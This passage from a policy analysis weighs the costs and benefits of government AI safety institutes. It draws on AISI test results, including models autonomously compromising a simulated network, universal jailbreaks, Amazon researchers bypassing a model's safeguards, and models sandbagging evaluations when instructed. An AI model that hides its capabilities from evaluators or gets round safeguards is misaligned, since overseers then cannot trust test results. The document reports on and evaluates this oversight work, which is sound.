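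Shulman and Thornley reject that last step as a basis for government policy. A state that gave full weight to all possible future people would demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept it. Their limit is therefore partly a political choice, but governments already make that choice whenever they put a value on a life in an ordinary safety rule.

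### Catastrophes compete for the same money

A country that paid 15.8% of its income to avoid an AI disaster would have less left for preventing pandemics and nuclear war. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that, for this reason, a project may not be worth doing even if its benefit exceeds its cost.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a later date, and each would halve consumption. People would give up to 40% of their consumption, now and later, to prevent one of them. They would give up to 60% to prevent both, rather than 80%, because each further sacrifice hurts more as they get poorer. Suppose each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption to prevent. Preventing either one alone passes the usual test, because people would give up more than the 35% it costs. The table shows the welfare from each choice, with numbers closer to zero being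 better.

| Choice | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Prevent neither | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | −4.73 |

The best choice is to prevent one catastrophe and accept the other. Martin and Pindyck then apply the method to seven real dangers, using inputs they call speculative. They find that five are worth preventing, but earthquakes and a climate catastrophe are not. If people dislike risk more, a climate catastrophe becomes worth preventing, while bioterrorism and storms no longer are. AI was not one of the seven, and adding a large and expensive eighth danger could again change which ones are worth preventing.

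This problem hardly affects an institute, though it is serious for proposals to spend a tenth of national income on AI safety. Martin and Pindyck confirm that the ordinary rule works for projects that are small compared with the economy, provided there are not too many of them. Shulman and Thornley's whole package would cost about 0.13% of American GDP a year, and AISI's average budget is about 0.003% of Britain's.

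Other dangers can even strengthen the case for each project. In the two-catastrophe example, people would pay 40% to prevent one catastrophe when they face both, but only 33% if it were the only one they faced. This is because the second danger makes the future poorer, and a poorer society suffers more from any further loss.

### A ceiling on protection

Research on computer security suggests a limit on how much protection is worth buying. In 2002 the accounting scholars Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb modeled how much a company should spend to prevent a data breach. They found that, for two broad types of security spending, the best amount is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) use this model to ask how much to spend on controlling what AI agents do.

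One version of the result takes only a few lines. Let L be the expected loss without protection, and suppose that spending z reduces it to L × e^(−az), where a measures how effective the spending is. The company wants to minimise the remaining loss plus the spending:

L × e^(−az) + z

The best amount to spend is z = ln(aL) ÷ a. The return on the first dollar is k = aL, so the best amount as a share of the expected loss is ln(k) ÷ k.

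| Return on the first dollar (k) | Best spending as a share of the expected loss |
|---|---|
| $1 or less | 0% |
| $2 | 35% |
| $2.72 | 37% |
| $10 | 23% |
| $100 | 5% |

The share peaks at 37% and then falls, because very effective protection removes most of the loss cheaply. Jones's risk curve has the same shape, so the 37% ceiling gives a rough check on his results. The removable part of his expected loss is 60% of a year's GDP, and 37% of that is 22% of a year's GDP, or 2.2% a year for ten years. Spending 15.8% a year over the same period would total more than twice the expected loss it could prevent, which is further evidence of a problem with the units.

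The ceiling can fail when protection is all-or-nothing. If a $90 lock prevents an expected loss of $100 and cheaper locks do nothing, buying it is sensible even though it costs 90% of the loss. Some protection against AI risk may also be all-or-nothing, for instance if a half-secure system for containing a dangerous model is no better than none. Gordon and Loeb also assume that the company cares only about average losses, whereas a society that dislikes large losses might reasonably pay more.

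For a safety institute, the top row of the table matters more than the ceiling of 2.2% of GDP, because AISI's budget is far below that ceiling. If the first dollar spent returns less than a dollar, the best amount to spend is zero, however large the expected loss.

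## How much must an institute reduce risk to be worth its cost?

An institute breaks even when it lowers the yearly chance of a disaster by its annual budget divided by the loss the disaster would cause. At £60 million a year, the budget planned for AISI before October 2026, an institute would have to lower the yearly chance of a £100 billion disaster by £60 million ÷ £100 billion, or 0.06 percentage points. If the disaster would kill everyone in Britain, lowering the yearly chance by about one in 2.3 million would be enough.

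Almost any programme can claim to meet a target that low. A harder test is to follow a warning through every step from finding a dangerous model to preventing harm. On that test, with invented but not unreasonable inputs, a £60 million institute loses about £54 million a year if the harm is £100 billion, gains about £135 million if it is £1 trillion, and breaks even at about £356 billion.

### The break-even rule

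The one-in-2.3-million figure depends on the number of people and the value of preventing one death. Britain had 69.6 million people in mid-2026, according to ONS's *Provisional population estimate for the UK* (2026). Assuming a value of £2 million per death prevented, the loss of the whole population would be £139 trillion, and the institute's annual cost of £60 million is about one part in 2.3 million of that. The result is the same per person. The institute costs each resident 86p a year, and someone who would pay £2 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death should pay 86p to avoid a one-in-2.3-million chance.

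The £2 million value per death is probably a little low. According to a Treasury answer republished by Parallel Parliament, the government uses one value of a prevented fatality across all departments and raises it each year with inflation and real incomes. The nearest official check is from the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. Its *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2.264 million in 2025 prices, of which £1.694 million is the human cost and the rest is financial. At that value, the required fall in risk is one in 2.6 million. At £2 million a death and AISI's average budget of £90 million, it is one in 1.5 million.

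British officials have to make a similar calculation under HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the official guide to appraising public spending. They work out a "switching value", the value an assumption would have to reach for the preferred option to stop being value for money. If they can't put a price on a benefit, they can calculate how large it would need to be, and should then use past evidence to explain whether that is likely.

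### Why such a low bar proves little

A break-even figure is useful when it can be compared with past evidence. *Valuing Global Safety Topic Note #1* (Little and MacLennan, 2026) gives the example of a £10,000 grant to design a safer way for ships' pilots to climb aboard at sea. The grant pays for itself if it eventually prevents 0.004 deaths or 0.75 injuries. Britain had about 400 incidents in 96,000 pilot transfers in 2022, so preventing 0.75 injuries is plausible.

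Shulman and Thornley do a similar calculation for pandemics. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, so spending $32 billion a year pays off if it lowers the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, or with a yearly chance of about 1%, so the spending would have to cut the risk by a fifth. They think the measures they propose could easily achieve this. A sceptic can disagree about how much the measures would reduce the risk, but both sides start from a known rate.

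A programme can also fail the test. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) concluded that the extra American spending on domestic security after the attacks of September 2001 was excessive, even under assumptions chosen to favour it. To be worth its cost, the extra spending would have had to stop 167 attacks a year that each did $1 billion of damage, or nearly one every two days.

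There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how much an institute reduces the risk. The American judge Richard Posner faced the same problem with bioterrorism. In a talk reported by the magazine Reason, he put the cost of a plague that would kill 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million a life plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. That research pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by one in 500,000, but no past evidence can show whether it does.

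When the possible loss is this large, even trivial spending passes a break-even test. A £1,000 grant for leaflets about AI risk would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of everyone in Britain dying by one in 139 billion. Nobody could show that the leaflets did that, or that they didn't raise the chance by the same amount. Mueller and Stewart call this reasoning "probability neglect", a term they take from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Officials who focus on the worst case can justify almost any expense, because they never have to ask how likely that case is or how much the spending changes the odds.

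### From a warning to a prevented loss

A better test asks what has to happen before an institute prevents any harm. It must detect a dangerous model that nobody else would have caught, the developer or the government must act on the warning, and the action must work. The institute will also sometimes raise false alarms, which delay safe models. Put together, its net value each year is:

Net value = p × s × u × a × e × H − (1 − p) × f × a × D − C

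The first term is the harm prevented, the second is the cost of false alarms, and the third is the budget. The values below are illustrative and do not come from data.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance each year that a developer releases a dangerous model | 1% |
| s | Chance that the institute detects the danger | 0.7 |
| u | Chance that nobody else would have caught it | 0.2 |
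| a | Chance that the developer or government acts on a warning | 0.3 |
| e | Share of the harm that the action averts | 0.5 |
| H | Harm if nobody acts | £100 billion or £1 trillion |
| f | Chance of a false alarm in a year with no dangerous release | 5% |
| D | Cost of delaying a safe model | £1 billion |
| C | Institute's budget | £60 million |

The £1 billion for a delay has to cover the developer's lost sales and whatever users lose by waiting. Anthropic earned about £1 billion a week in the third quarter of 2026.

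Multiplying s, u, a and e gives 0.021, so the institute prevents 2.1% of the expected harm, even though it detects 70% of dangerous models. The share is this small mainly because others would have caught four-fifths of the dangers anyway and people ignore seven in ten warnings.

| Harm (H) | Harm prevented per year | False alarms | Budget | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 billion | £21 million | £15 million | £60 million | −£54 million |
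| £356 billion | £75 million | £15 million | £60 million | About zero |
| £1 trillion | £210 million | £15 million | £60 million | +£135 million |

A harm of £356 billion is about 12% of Britain's annual national income, or the equivalent of 178,000 deaths valued at £2 million each. With a £90 million budget, the institute would break even if the harm were about £500 billion.

The chain also makes the extinction case easier to judge. If a £60 million institute removes only 2.1% of the risk and the other inputs are unchanged, it is worth its cost when the yearly chance of everyone in Britain dying is at least one in 39,000. The group of forecasters who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.38% would be above that threshold, since their figure is about one in 20,000 a year if it covers the rest of this century. Yann LeCun's figure of below 0.01% would be less than one in 700,000 a year, which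 is too low.

### Which inputs matter most

Doubling p, s, u or e doubles the harm prevented, but some of these inputs are more uncertain than others. The detection rate, assumed to be 0.7, can't exceed 1, whereas the chance of a dangerous release could easily be 0.1% instead of 1%. The next table changes one input at a time across a wide but invented range, starting from the £1 trillion case, in which the net value is +£135 million.

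| Input | Low value | Net value | High value | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm (H) | £100 billion | −£54 million | £10 trillion | +£2,025 million |
| Dangerous release (p) | 0.1% | −£54 million | 5% | +£976 million |
| Nobody else catches it (u) | 0.02 | −£54 million | 0.5 | +£450 million |
| Someone acts (a) | 0.05 | −£27 million | 0.8 | +£460 million |
| Share averted (e) | 0.1 | −£33 million | 0.9 | +£303 million |
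| Detection (s) | 0.3 | +£15 million | 0.9 | +£195 million |
| Cost of delay (D) | £100 million | +£149 million | £10 billion | +£2 million |
| False alarms (f) | 1% | +£147 million | 20% | +£91 million |

The size of the harm and the chance of a dangerous release matter most, but an institute can do little about either. Among the inputs it can influence, u and a matter more than s. An institute that already detects most dangers would gain more by working on problems that companies neglect, or getting its warnings acted on, than by making its tests slightly more accurate.

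Acting on more warnings doesn't always make the institute worth its cost, because people also act on more false alarms. If the harm is £100 billion and someone acts on every warning, the institute prevents £70 million of harm a year but causes £50 million of needless delays. After subtracting the cost of running the institute, the net loss is £40 million a year.

Small errors also compound. If p, s, u, a and e are each a fifth lower than assumed, the harm prevented falls by about two-thirds and the £135 million gain becomes a £3 million loss. HM Treasury warns that officials tend to overestimate benefits, and tells them to lower their estimates from the start. If all five estimates are optimistic, their product needs a larger correction than any one of them.

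### What the formula leaves out

The formula does not account for false reassurance. In the example, the institute misses 30% of dangerous models, so each year there is a 0.3% chance that it passes one that goes on to do £1 trillion of harm, an expected loss of £3 billion. If ministers and customers relaxed after a clean result and this made the harm in those cases 4.5% worse, the extra £135 million of expected damage would cancel the whole gain.

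Deterrence could easily outweigh that. A developer that expects a government test may check its model more carefully, which lowers p before the institute finds anything. Lowering p from 1% to 0.99% would be worth nearly £100 million a year, more than the institute's budget. Both effects are too small to observe directly, but either could determine whether the institute is worth its cost.

The example also counts AISI's full £60 million budget as the cost of testing, though some of that money pays for research and for advice to ministers. If only half the budget went on testing, the break-even harm would fall from £356 billion to about £214 billion, but the other half would need a separate justification.

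The British government would probably not judge AISI by this kind of calculation. HM Treasury says that officials usually compare defence proposals by how cheaply they meet a set objective, because the security they provide is hard to value in money. It also tells officials not to reject a proposal merely because its measurable benefits fall below its cost. The formula is therefore more useful for finding where an institute is weakest than for deciding whether to close it.

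### Does the hedge work if alignment is easy or hard?

The formula can be used to test the claim that an institute is a hedge, worth having whether alignment proves easy or hard. If alignment is easy, dangerous releases are rare (low p) but fixes usually work (high e). If it is hard, p is high and e is low, so the changes partly cancel out in p × e. With a harm of £1 trillion and the other inputs unchanged, the institute breaks even when p × e is about 0.18%.

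However, the main objections to the hedging claim concern two other inputs, u and s. If companies find most faults themselves, u is lower in the easy case, and if models hide their behaviour, s is lower in the hard case. The last column of the table includes these changes.

| Alignment | p | e | Net value | Further change | Net value after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.2% | 0.8 | −£8 million | u falls from 0.2 to 0.1 | −£41 million |
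| Intermediate | 1% | 0.5 | +£135 million | None | +£135 million |
| Hard | 5% | 0.1 | +£136 million | s falls from 0.7 to 0.2 | −£14 million |

On these numbers, the strict claim fails. The institute is worth its cost if alignment is of intermediate difficulty, when dangers are fairly common and both tests and fixes still work, but not if alignment is very easy or very hard.

Like plenty of sensible protection, an institute can be worth its cost without paying off in every possible future, as long as it pays off on average over the futures that seem possible when the money is spent. A minister who doesn't know how hard alignment is, and gives the easy, intermediate and hard cases equal chances, should expect a gain of about £27 million a year. If she thinks the easy and hard cases are equally likely, the average gain stays positive as long as the intermediate case has more than about a one-in-six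 chance.

The hard case also depends on what the government can do with a warning. The assumption that action averts only a tenth of the harm makes sense if the government can only ask the developer to fix a model that nobody knows how to fix. If it could keep the model off the market, action might avert half the harm, and the £14 million loss would become a £226 million gain even with the lower detection rate. AISI has no power to do this, so its value as a hedge against hard alignment may depend more on whether Parliament grants that power than on the institute's budget.

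The harm probably also differs across the three cases. Losing control of a misaligned system could cost far more than £1 trillion. If it cost £10 trillion, an institute would return £526 million a year in the hard case, even with the lower detection rate and no power to block a release. Criminals misusing a well-behaved model might do less damage, and if that damage were £100 billion, the institute would lose £72 million in the easy case. People who mostly fear loss of control can therefore support an institute even if they are fairly pessimistic about its tests, but hedging isn't a good enough reason for those who expect alignment to be easy.

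### What a test result is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision it could change. If no possible result would change the decision, the information is worth nothing, however accurate it is.

Suppose one new model appears each year, nobody else tests it, and a minister can delay it. The other inputs are the same as before: a 1% chance that the model is dangerous, a test that detects 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and a delay that averts half the harm if the model is dangerous and costs £1 billion if it is safe.

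If the harm would be £100 billion, a minister without a test should release the model. Delaying it would, on average, avert £500 million of harm but cost £990 million. With a test, she can delay only the models that fail. This averts £350 million of harm at a cost of £50 million, so the test is worth £300 million.

| Harm | Best decision without a test | Best decision with a test | Value of the test |
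|---|---|---|---|
| £10 billion | Release | Release, even after a warning | £0 |
| £100 billion | Release | Delay after a warning | £300 million |
| £200 billion | Delay | Release after a clean result | £640 million |
| £500 billion | Delay | Release after a clean result | £190 million |
| £1 trillion | Delay | Delay, even after a clean result | £0 |

The test is worth most when the choice between releasing and delaying a model is closest. It is worthless when the potential harm is below about £14 billion, because the minister should release even a model that fails, or above about £627 billion, because the minister should delay even a model that passes. At £1 trillion, a model that passes still has a 0.3% chance of being dangerous, and delaying it would avert £1.6 billion of harm on average at a cost of about £1 billion. A better test that caught 90% of dangerous models would lower that chance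 to about 0.1%, and the minister could then release a model that passed.

The institute's best result at £1 trillion came from the causal chain, because it assumed that models are released by default and that people usually ignore warnings. A warning that occasionally stops a disaster is then very valuable. A minister free to choose the best policy would not need a warning, because she would already be delaying every release.

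If the harm is £100 billion, the same test is worth £300 million to a minister with full powers and no other source of information, but only about £6 million in the causal chain. The test is equally accurate in both cases, but in the causal chain other people would have caught most of the dangers, and the government or developer acts on only three warnings in ten. At that level of harm, £300 million is five times the institute's budget, while £6 million is a tenth of it and too little to justify the spending.

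### The option to act later

An institute may be worth funding even in years when its tests change nothing, because expertise takes time to build. The institute has to hire testers and get them security clearances, and the testers need practice on several generations of models before ministers can rely on their judgement.

HM Treasury calls the formal version of this argument real options analysis. Analysts use it to assess whether a project can be designed so that officials can change course as they learn more. The Treasury recommends it for projects that are very uncertain or hard to reverse, but warns that the probabilities it requires can make the answer look more precise than it is.

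Consider a government that doesn't know whether advanced AI will prove seriously dangerous and will find out in three years. It has three choices:

- It can fund a full institute now for £60 million a year.
- It can keep a core team for £20 million a year and expand it in one year if necessary.
- It can wait, in which case building an institute from nothing will take three years.

To isolate the value of being ready, this comparison assumes that neither the core team nor the full institute prevents any harm in the first three years. If the danger then proves serious, a full institute is worth £195 million a year before subtracting its costs, as in the £1 trillion example, and the government spends £60 million a year under all three plans. If the danger doesn't prove serious, the government closes whatever it has built. The table gives the average result over six years, after which the three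 plans are the same.

| Chance that the danger proves serious | Full institute now | Core team now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −£140 million | −£39 million | −£18 million |
| 40% | −£18 million | +£24 million | −£72 million |
| 80% | +£144 million | +£108 million | −£144 million |

Waiting is best if the chance is below about 15%, the core team is best if it is between about 15% and 62%, and the full institute is best if it is higher. Discounting future sums at HM Treasury's standard 3.5% a year raises these thresholds slightly, to 17% and 66%.

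Option value is therefore a better argument for having an institute than for having a large one. It supports keeping a team that is good enough to expand quickly, but only if £20 million a year can sustain one. If the best people leave because the team is too small to do interesting work, or if their knowledge goes out of date with each new generation of models, the small team may not be able to expand when the government needs it to.

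An option also has value only if the government can use it, which requires the money to expand, the legal authority to act and the willingness to close the institute if the danger fades. Public bodies rarely close because a risk turned out to be smaller than expected. If the government would keep the full institute running regardless, the early spending is a long-term commitment, and the saving assumed in the table disappears.

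### Would a more cautious country spend more?

The calculations so far treat a 1% chance of losing £1 trillion as equal to a certain loss of £10 billion, although people who dislike risk would pay more than £10 billion to avoid that chance. Even so, a more cautious country does not always have reason to spend more on an AI safety institute.

An institute can support both self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller, and self-protection, which makes a loss less likely. In *Self-insurance, self-protection and increased risk aversion*, Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1985) showed that more cautious people spend more on self-insurance but not necessarily more on self-protection.

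The reason is that self-protection makes the worst outcome worse. Suppose a household has £100 and a 60% chance of losing £60, and spending £5 would lower that chance to 50%. The spending prevents £6 of losses on average, so a household that doesn't mind risk will buy it. A cautious household may refuse, because it would still have a 50% chance of the loss, which would now leave it with £35 instead of £40. If its welfare is −1 ÷ wealth, a standard way to represent a fairly cautious person, the original gamble is as good to it as a certain £52.63, and spending the £5 lowers that to £51.15.

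The result reverses when the loss is unlikely. If the same £5 lowered the chance from 12% to 2%, the household that doesn't mind risk would again gain £1 on average, but the cautious one would gain the equivalent of £7.10. Hofmann's *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving* finds that more cautious people generally choose more self-protection only if the chance of loss is small enough, when they pay for protection in advance and can also save. In the household example, the threshold for small cuts in risk is a 29% chance of loss.

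An institute is usually on the favourable side of that line. With a 1% yearly chance of losing £1 trillion, about a third of Britain's annual income, a country as cautious as that household would value a small cut in the risk at about one and a half times its average benefit. The £210 million of harm prevented in the worked example would be worth about £310 million. In the worst outcome, the extra cost of 86p a person would make little difference to a country that had lost a third of its income. The extra cost would matter much more if the programme took a tenth of national income.

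For someone who thinks a disaster is more likely than not, being more cautious is a reason to fund ways to reduce the damage, such as hospital backups or stores of medicine, ahead of small reductions in the chance that it happens. A finance ministry therefore can't assume that greater public fear of AI justifies a bigger testing budget.

An institute also may not count as self-protection at all. Peter (2024) argues in *The economics of self-protection* that the term should exclude spending that lowers the chance of a large loss but raises the chance of a small one by more. The institute in the worked example does this. Each year it has a 0.04% chance of preventing or reducing a catastrophe and a 1.5% chance of causing a needless £1 billion delay. It accepts a higher chance of a small loss in return for protection against a rare large one, so it resembles buying insurance more than new wiring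 or a dike does.

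## Is there evidence that the institutes reduce risk?

Institutes clearly can detect dangerous abilities in AI models, and companies and governments have acted after some of their findings. It is much less clear whether the institutes find dangers others would have missed, or whether anyone would have acted without them. The official accounts of AISI's work include no estimate of how much harm it has prevented.

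To be worth its cost, an institute has to succeed at each of these steps, from detecting a risk to averting harm. Most of the detailed evidence comes from AISI itself, which has an interest in looking useful, although some of its published work reflects badly on its own tests.

### Detection

AISI tested more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years and published the trends in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its staff normally repeated each task ten times on each model.

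| What AISI tested | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks | Under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% in 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% in mid-2025 |
| Simplified steps towards a model copying itself | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% in summer 2025 |
| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |

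The last row compares two unnamed models released six months apart, so it doesn't show that any one model became safer. In a separate AISI study, non-experts who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure, compared with a group that had only the internet. Because it had a comparison group, the study is better evidence of danger than a model's test score, though writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out in a laboratory.

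AISI's most dramatic result came in December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how three OpenAI models fared against AISI's hardest simulated company network. Staff gave each model a goal and left it to work alone. AISI had planted a route for the models to find in an earlier simulation, but not in this one. The table combines run counts from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) with costs and times from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

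| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are unlikely to be luck, since a model with a true success rate below about 78% would manage this less than 5% of the time. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to get through a smaller, weakly defended network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

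The test conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, and no security team watched the network. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and its software lacked the latest updates. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The result is weak evidence about whether a criminal with the public version could break into a bank. But AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or human help might allow the models to get further.

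### What an evaluation costs

At the median prices, the 23 successful runs cost about $7,000 in total, and the quickest took just over five hours and cost an estimated $50. But Thesis9 reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network. AISI hasn't said how many people worked on it. If ten technical staff did, at the average budget of nearly £700,000 per technical employee per year, the network would have cost about £2.9 million ($3.9 million), and the successful runs would have added less than 0.2%.

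AISI expected the test network to remain challenging for some time, but two models solved it the first time it was used. AISI can still use the network to compare other companies' models, and is planning a harder version. But the cost of a useful result depends mostly on how long a test stays difficult, and that time is getting shorter.

### What the tests might miss

AISI cannot count the dangers it misses, so nobody can check a figure such as the 70% detection rate in the worked example. Some evidence suggests that the misses matter. When staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions they gave one model, its score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. A hurried test before a release could easily understate a model's ability by that much. AISI has also revised its forecasts of hacking ability upwards several times this year.

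A model might also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI says that models can do this when told to, but that it has not caught one doing so unprompted. Its detection methods worked well on small models but were less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task. The lack of detected cases is therefore less reassuring for the most capable models, which matter most.

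### Novelty

OpenAI already suspected much of what AISI found. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety policy. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. SecurityWeek reported that in OpenAI's own tests, the model had also found two previously unknown software flaws by itself. AISI's result supported the Critical rating but did not reveal a danger that OpenAI had overlooked.

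AISI compares more favourably with Irregular, an independent private company that tests models for OpenAI and also examined GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI later watched the same model take over a network with many standard defences. Both findings could be right, because the targets differed and AISI's had no human defenders. Irregular scored the model at only 52% for evading detection, barely above its predecessor's 51%, and AISI's test did not measure whether the model could evade a security team.

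The order of publication doesn't show who knew what first. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and for its first two years it shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. OpenAI's rating of that model may have drawn on AISI's private findings. If so, the public record understates how original AISI's findings were.

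AISI has also found "universal jailbreaks" in every system it has tested. These get round a model's safeguards for many different harmful requests. One attack, which took an expert 10 minutes, used a publicly known weakness that the developer could have found for itself. Another took more than 7 hours and required AISI to invent a new method.

Outsiders have a clearer advantage in comparing companies, since a developer rarely gets to test a rival's unreleased model. Working with the security company Gray Swan, AISI found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, with capability accounting for about 10% of the differences in resistance. AISI also studies models that have no large company behind them to fix their faults. In October 2026, it reported that filtering dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight protein models was effective,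 but that further training could undo the effect.

None of this evidence shows what share of dangers only an institute would catch. AISI could start to estimate that share by asking each developer to list the faults it already knows about before seeing AISI's results, then counting the serious faults AISI found that are not on the list.

### Action by companies and ministers

OpenAI told The Guardian that, after AISI's test, it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for the riskier kinds of cyber help and stricter vetting of users who want fewer restrictions. The test may have prompted these steps, but OpenAI had already said that a Critical model needed additional safeguards before release, so it might have taken them without AISI.

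The same doubt applies to the improvement from 10 minutes to 7 hours. The UK government said that AISI was working with companies to strengthen their safeguards. AISI attributes the progress to companies adding more layers of protection, such as better monitoring of users' requests, and putting more effort into finding and fixing jailbreaks. AISI helped find and fix jailbreaks, but how much this contributed is unknown. Simple, widely available attacks still defeated the safeguards of some other models.

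The best British example of official action is a warning to possible victims. After the December result, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The centre had helped AISI design the simulated network, so it had good reason to trust the result.

The warning also came with a rough deadline. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and open-weight models are four to seven months behind, so one of similar ability might appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. A hospital will benefit from the warning only if it uses the time to improve its defences, and the centre can't compel most organisations to act.

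Burnham's use of the AISI directors' letter in Parliament is still the clearest case of a minister citing the institute. When AISI published its trends, the UK government promised to use them "to inform policy decisions", but that promise is hard to check because officials rarely record which evidence changed a decision.

### The American withdrawal of June 2026

In the United States, the government took much stronger action than Britain has, but it is difficult to connect that action to CAISI's tests.

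In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, adding to its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the blog post *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the administration had opposed oversight but changed its mind after seeing how well Anthropic's Mythos could find and exploit software flaws.

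On 2 June the president issued an order on advanced AI. It called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The Center for American Progress quotes a clause in the order stating that nothing in that section authorised "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Ten days after the order was issued, the Commerce Department forced two models off the market.

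| Date in 2026 | Event | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Release of Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Export controls on both models, which Anthropic then withdrew for all users | Commerce Department, after learning of a report by Amazon researchers |
| 12–30 June | Tests of Fable 5's old and new safeguards | CAISI and Anthropic |
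| 26 June | Return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations | US government and Anthropic |
| 30 June | End of the export controls | Commerce Department, citing its Bureau of Industry and Security |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find several software vulnerabilities. The order barred foreigners from using the models, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality fast enough. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

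That is CAISI's only documented part in the affair, and the description of its verdict comes from the company it was testing. Amazon, not CAISI, supplied the finding that set off the withdrawal. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department under secretary, told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, found that the government had relied on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert-led evaluation. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls, he cited an evaluation by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

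CAISI may have done more before the release. Anthropic said government officials had helped test the model and assured the company it was safe. If CAISI's staff were among those officials, the Commerce Department overruled its own experts within three days of the launch.

People still dispute whether the withdrawal prevented any harm. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the most worrying piece of code. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. If Anthropic is right, the public lost access to a useful model for 19 days because of a false alarm. A quick test by CAISI before the order might have settled the matter, so an institute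 could also help by stopping a government from overreacting.

Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* names two White House offices that OpenAI consulted, and CAISI is not one of them. The administration approved a wide release in July. The government clearly delayed a frontier model, but it is not clear that an institute's findings caused the delay.

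### Harm averted

AISI's published results measure the models but not AISI's effect on them. Its annual review, *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), is a director's account of his own institute's achievements.

In December 2025 a parliamentary committee asked Liz Kendall, then the science and technology secretary, how she would measure success. Her department was AISI's parent department, but her answer included no indicator for the institute (Kendall, 2025). She listed indicators such as the number of life sciences companies on the stock market and the share of civil servants in digital jobs. For a bill on cyber security, she promised to monitor the number and cost of future attacks.

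Kendall's letter also gives her department's estimate that each pound of public research eventually brings £8 of net economic benefit. That estimate is an average across all civil research, and it measures economic gains. Applying it to AISI's £66 million allocation for 2025/26 would give £528 million, but that figure can't show whether testing AI models prevents disasters.

Counting disasters wouldn't work either. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% and an institute removes 2.1% of it, as in the worked example, leaving 0.979%. Detecting that difference reliably would take more than three million years of records with the institute and as many without it. Cyberattacks are common enough to count, but better AI could increase their number even while AISI was preventing some.

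An auditor could still measure the earlier steps: how many serious faults were new to the developer, how many the developer fixed, and whether the fixes survived a second test. Fixes that failed quickly would be good evidence that an institute was achieving little, but even if the fixes held, the auditor would face the harder question of whether anyone would have exploited the original faults.

### When testing itself causes harm

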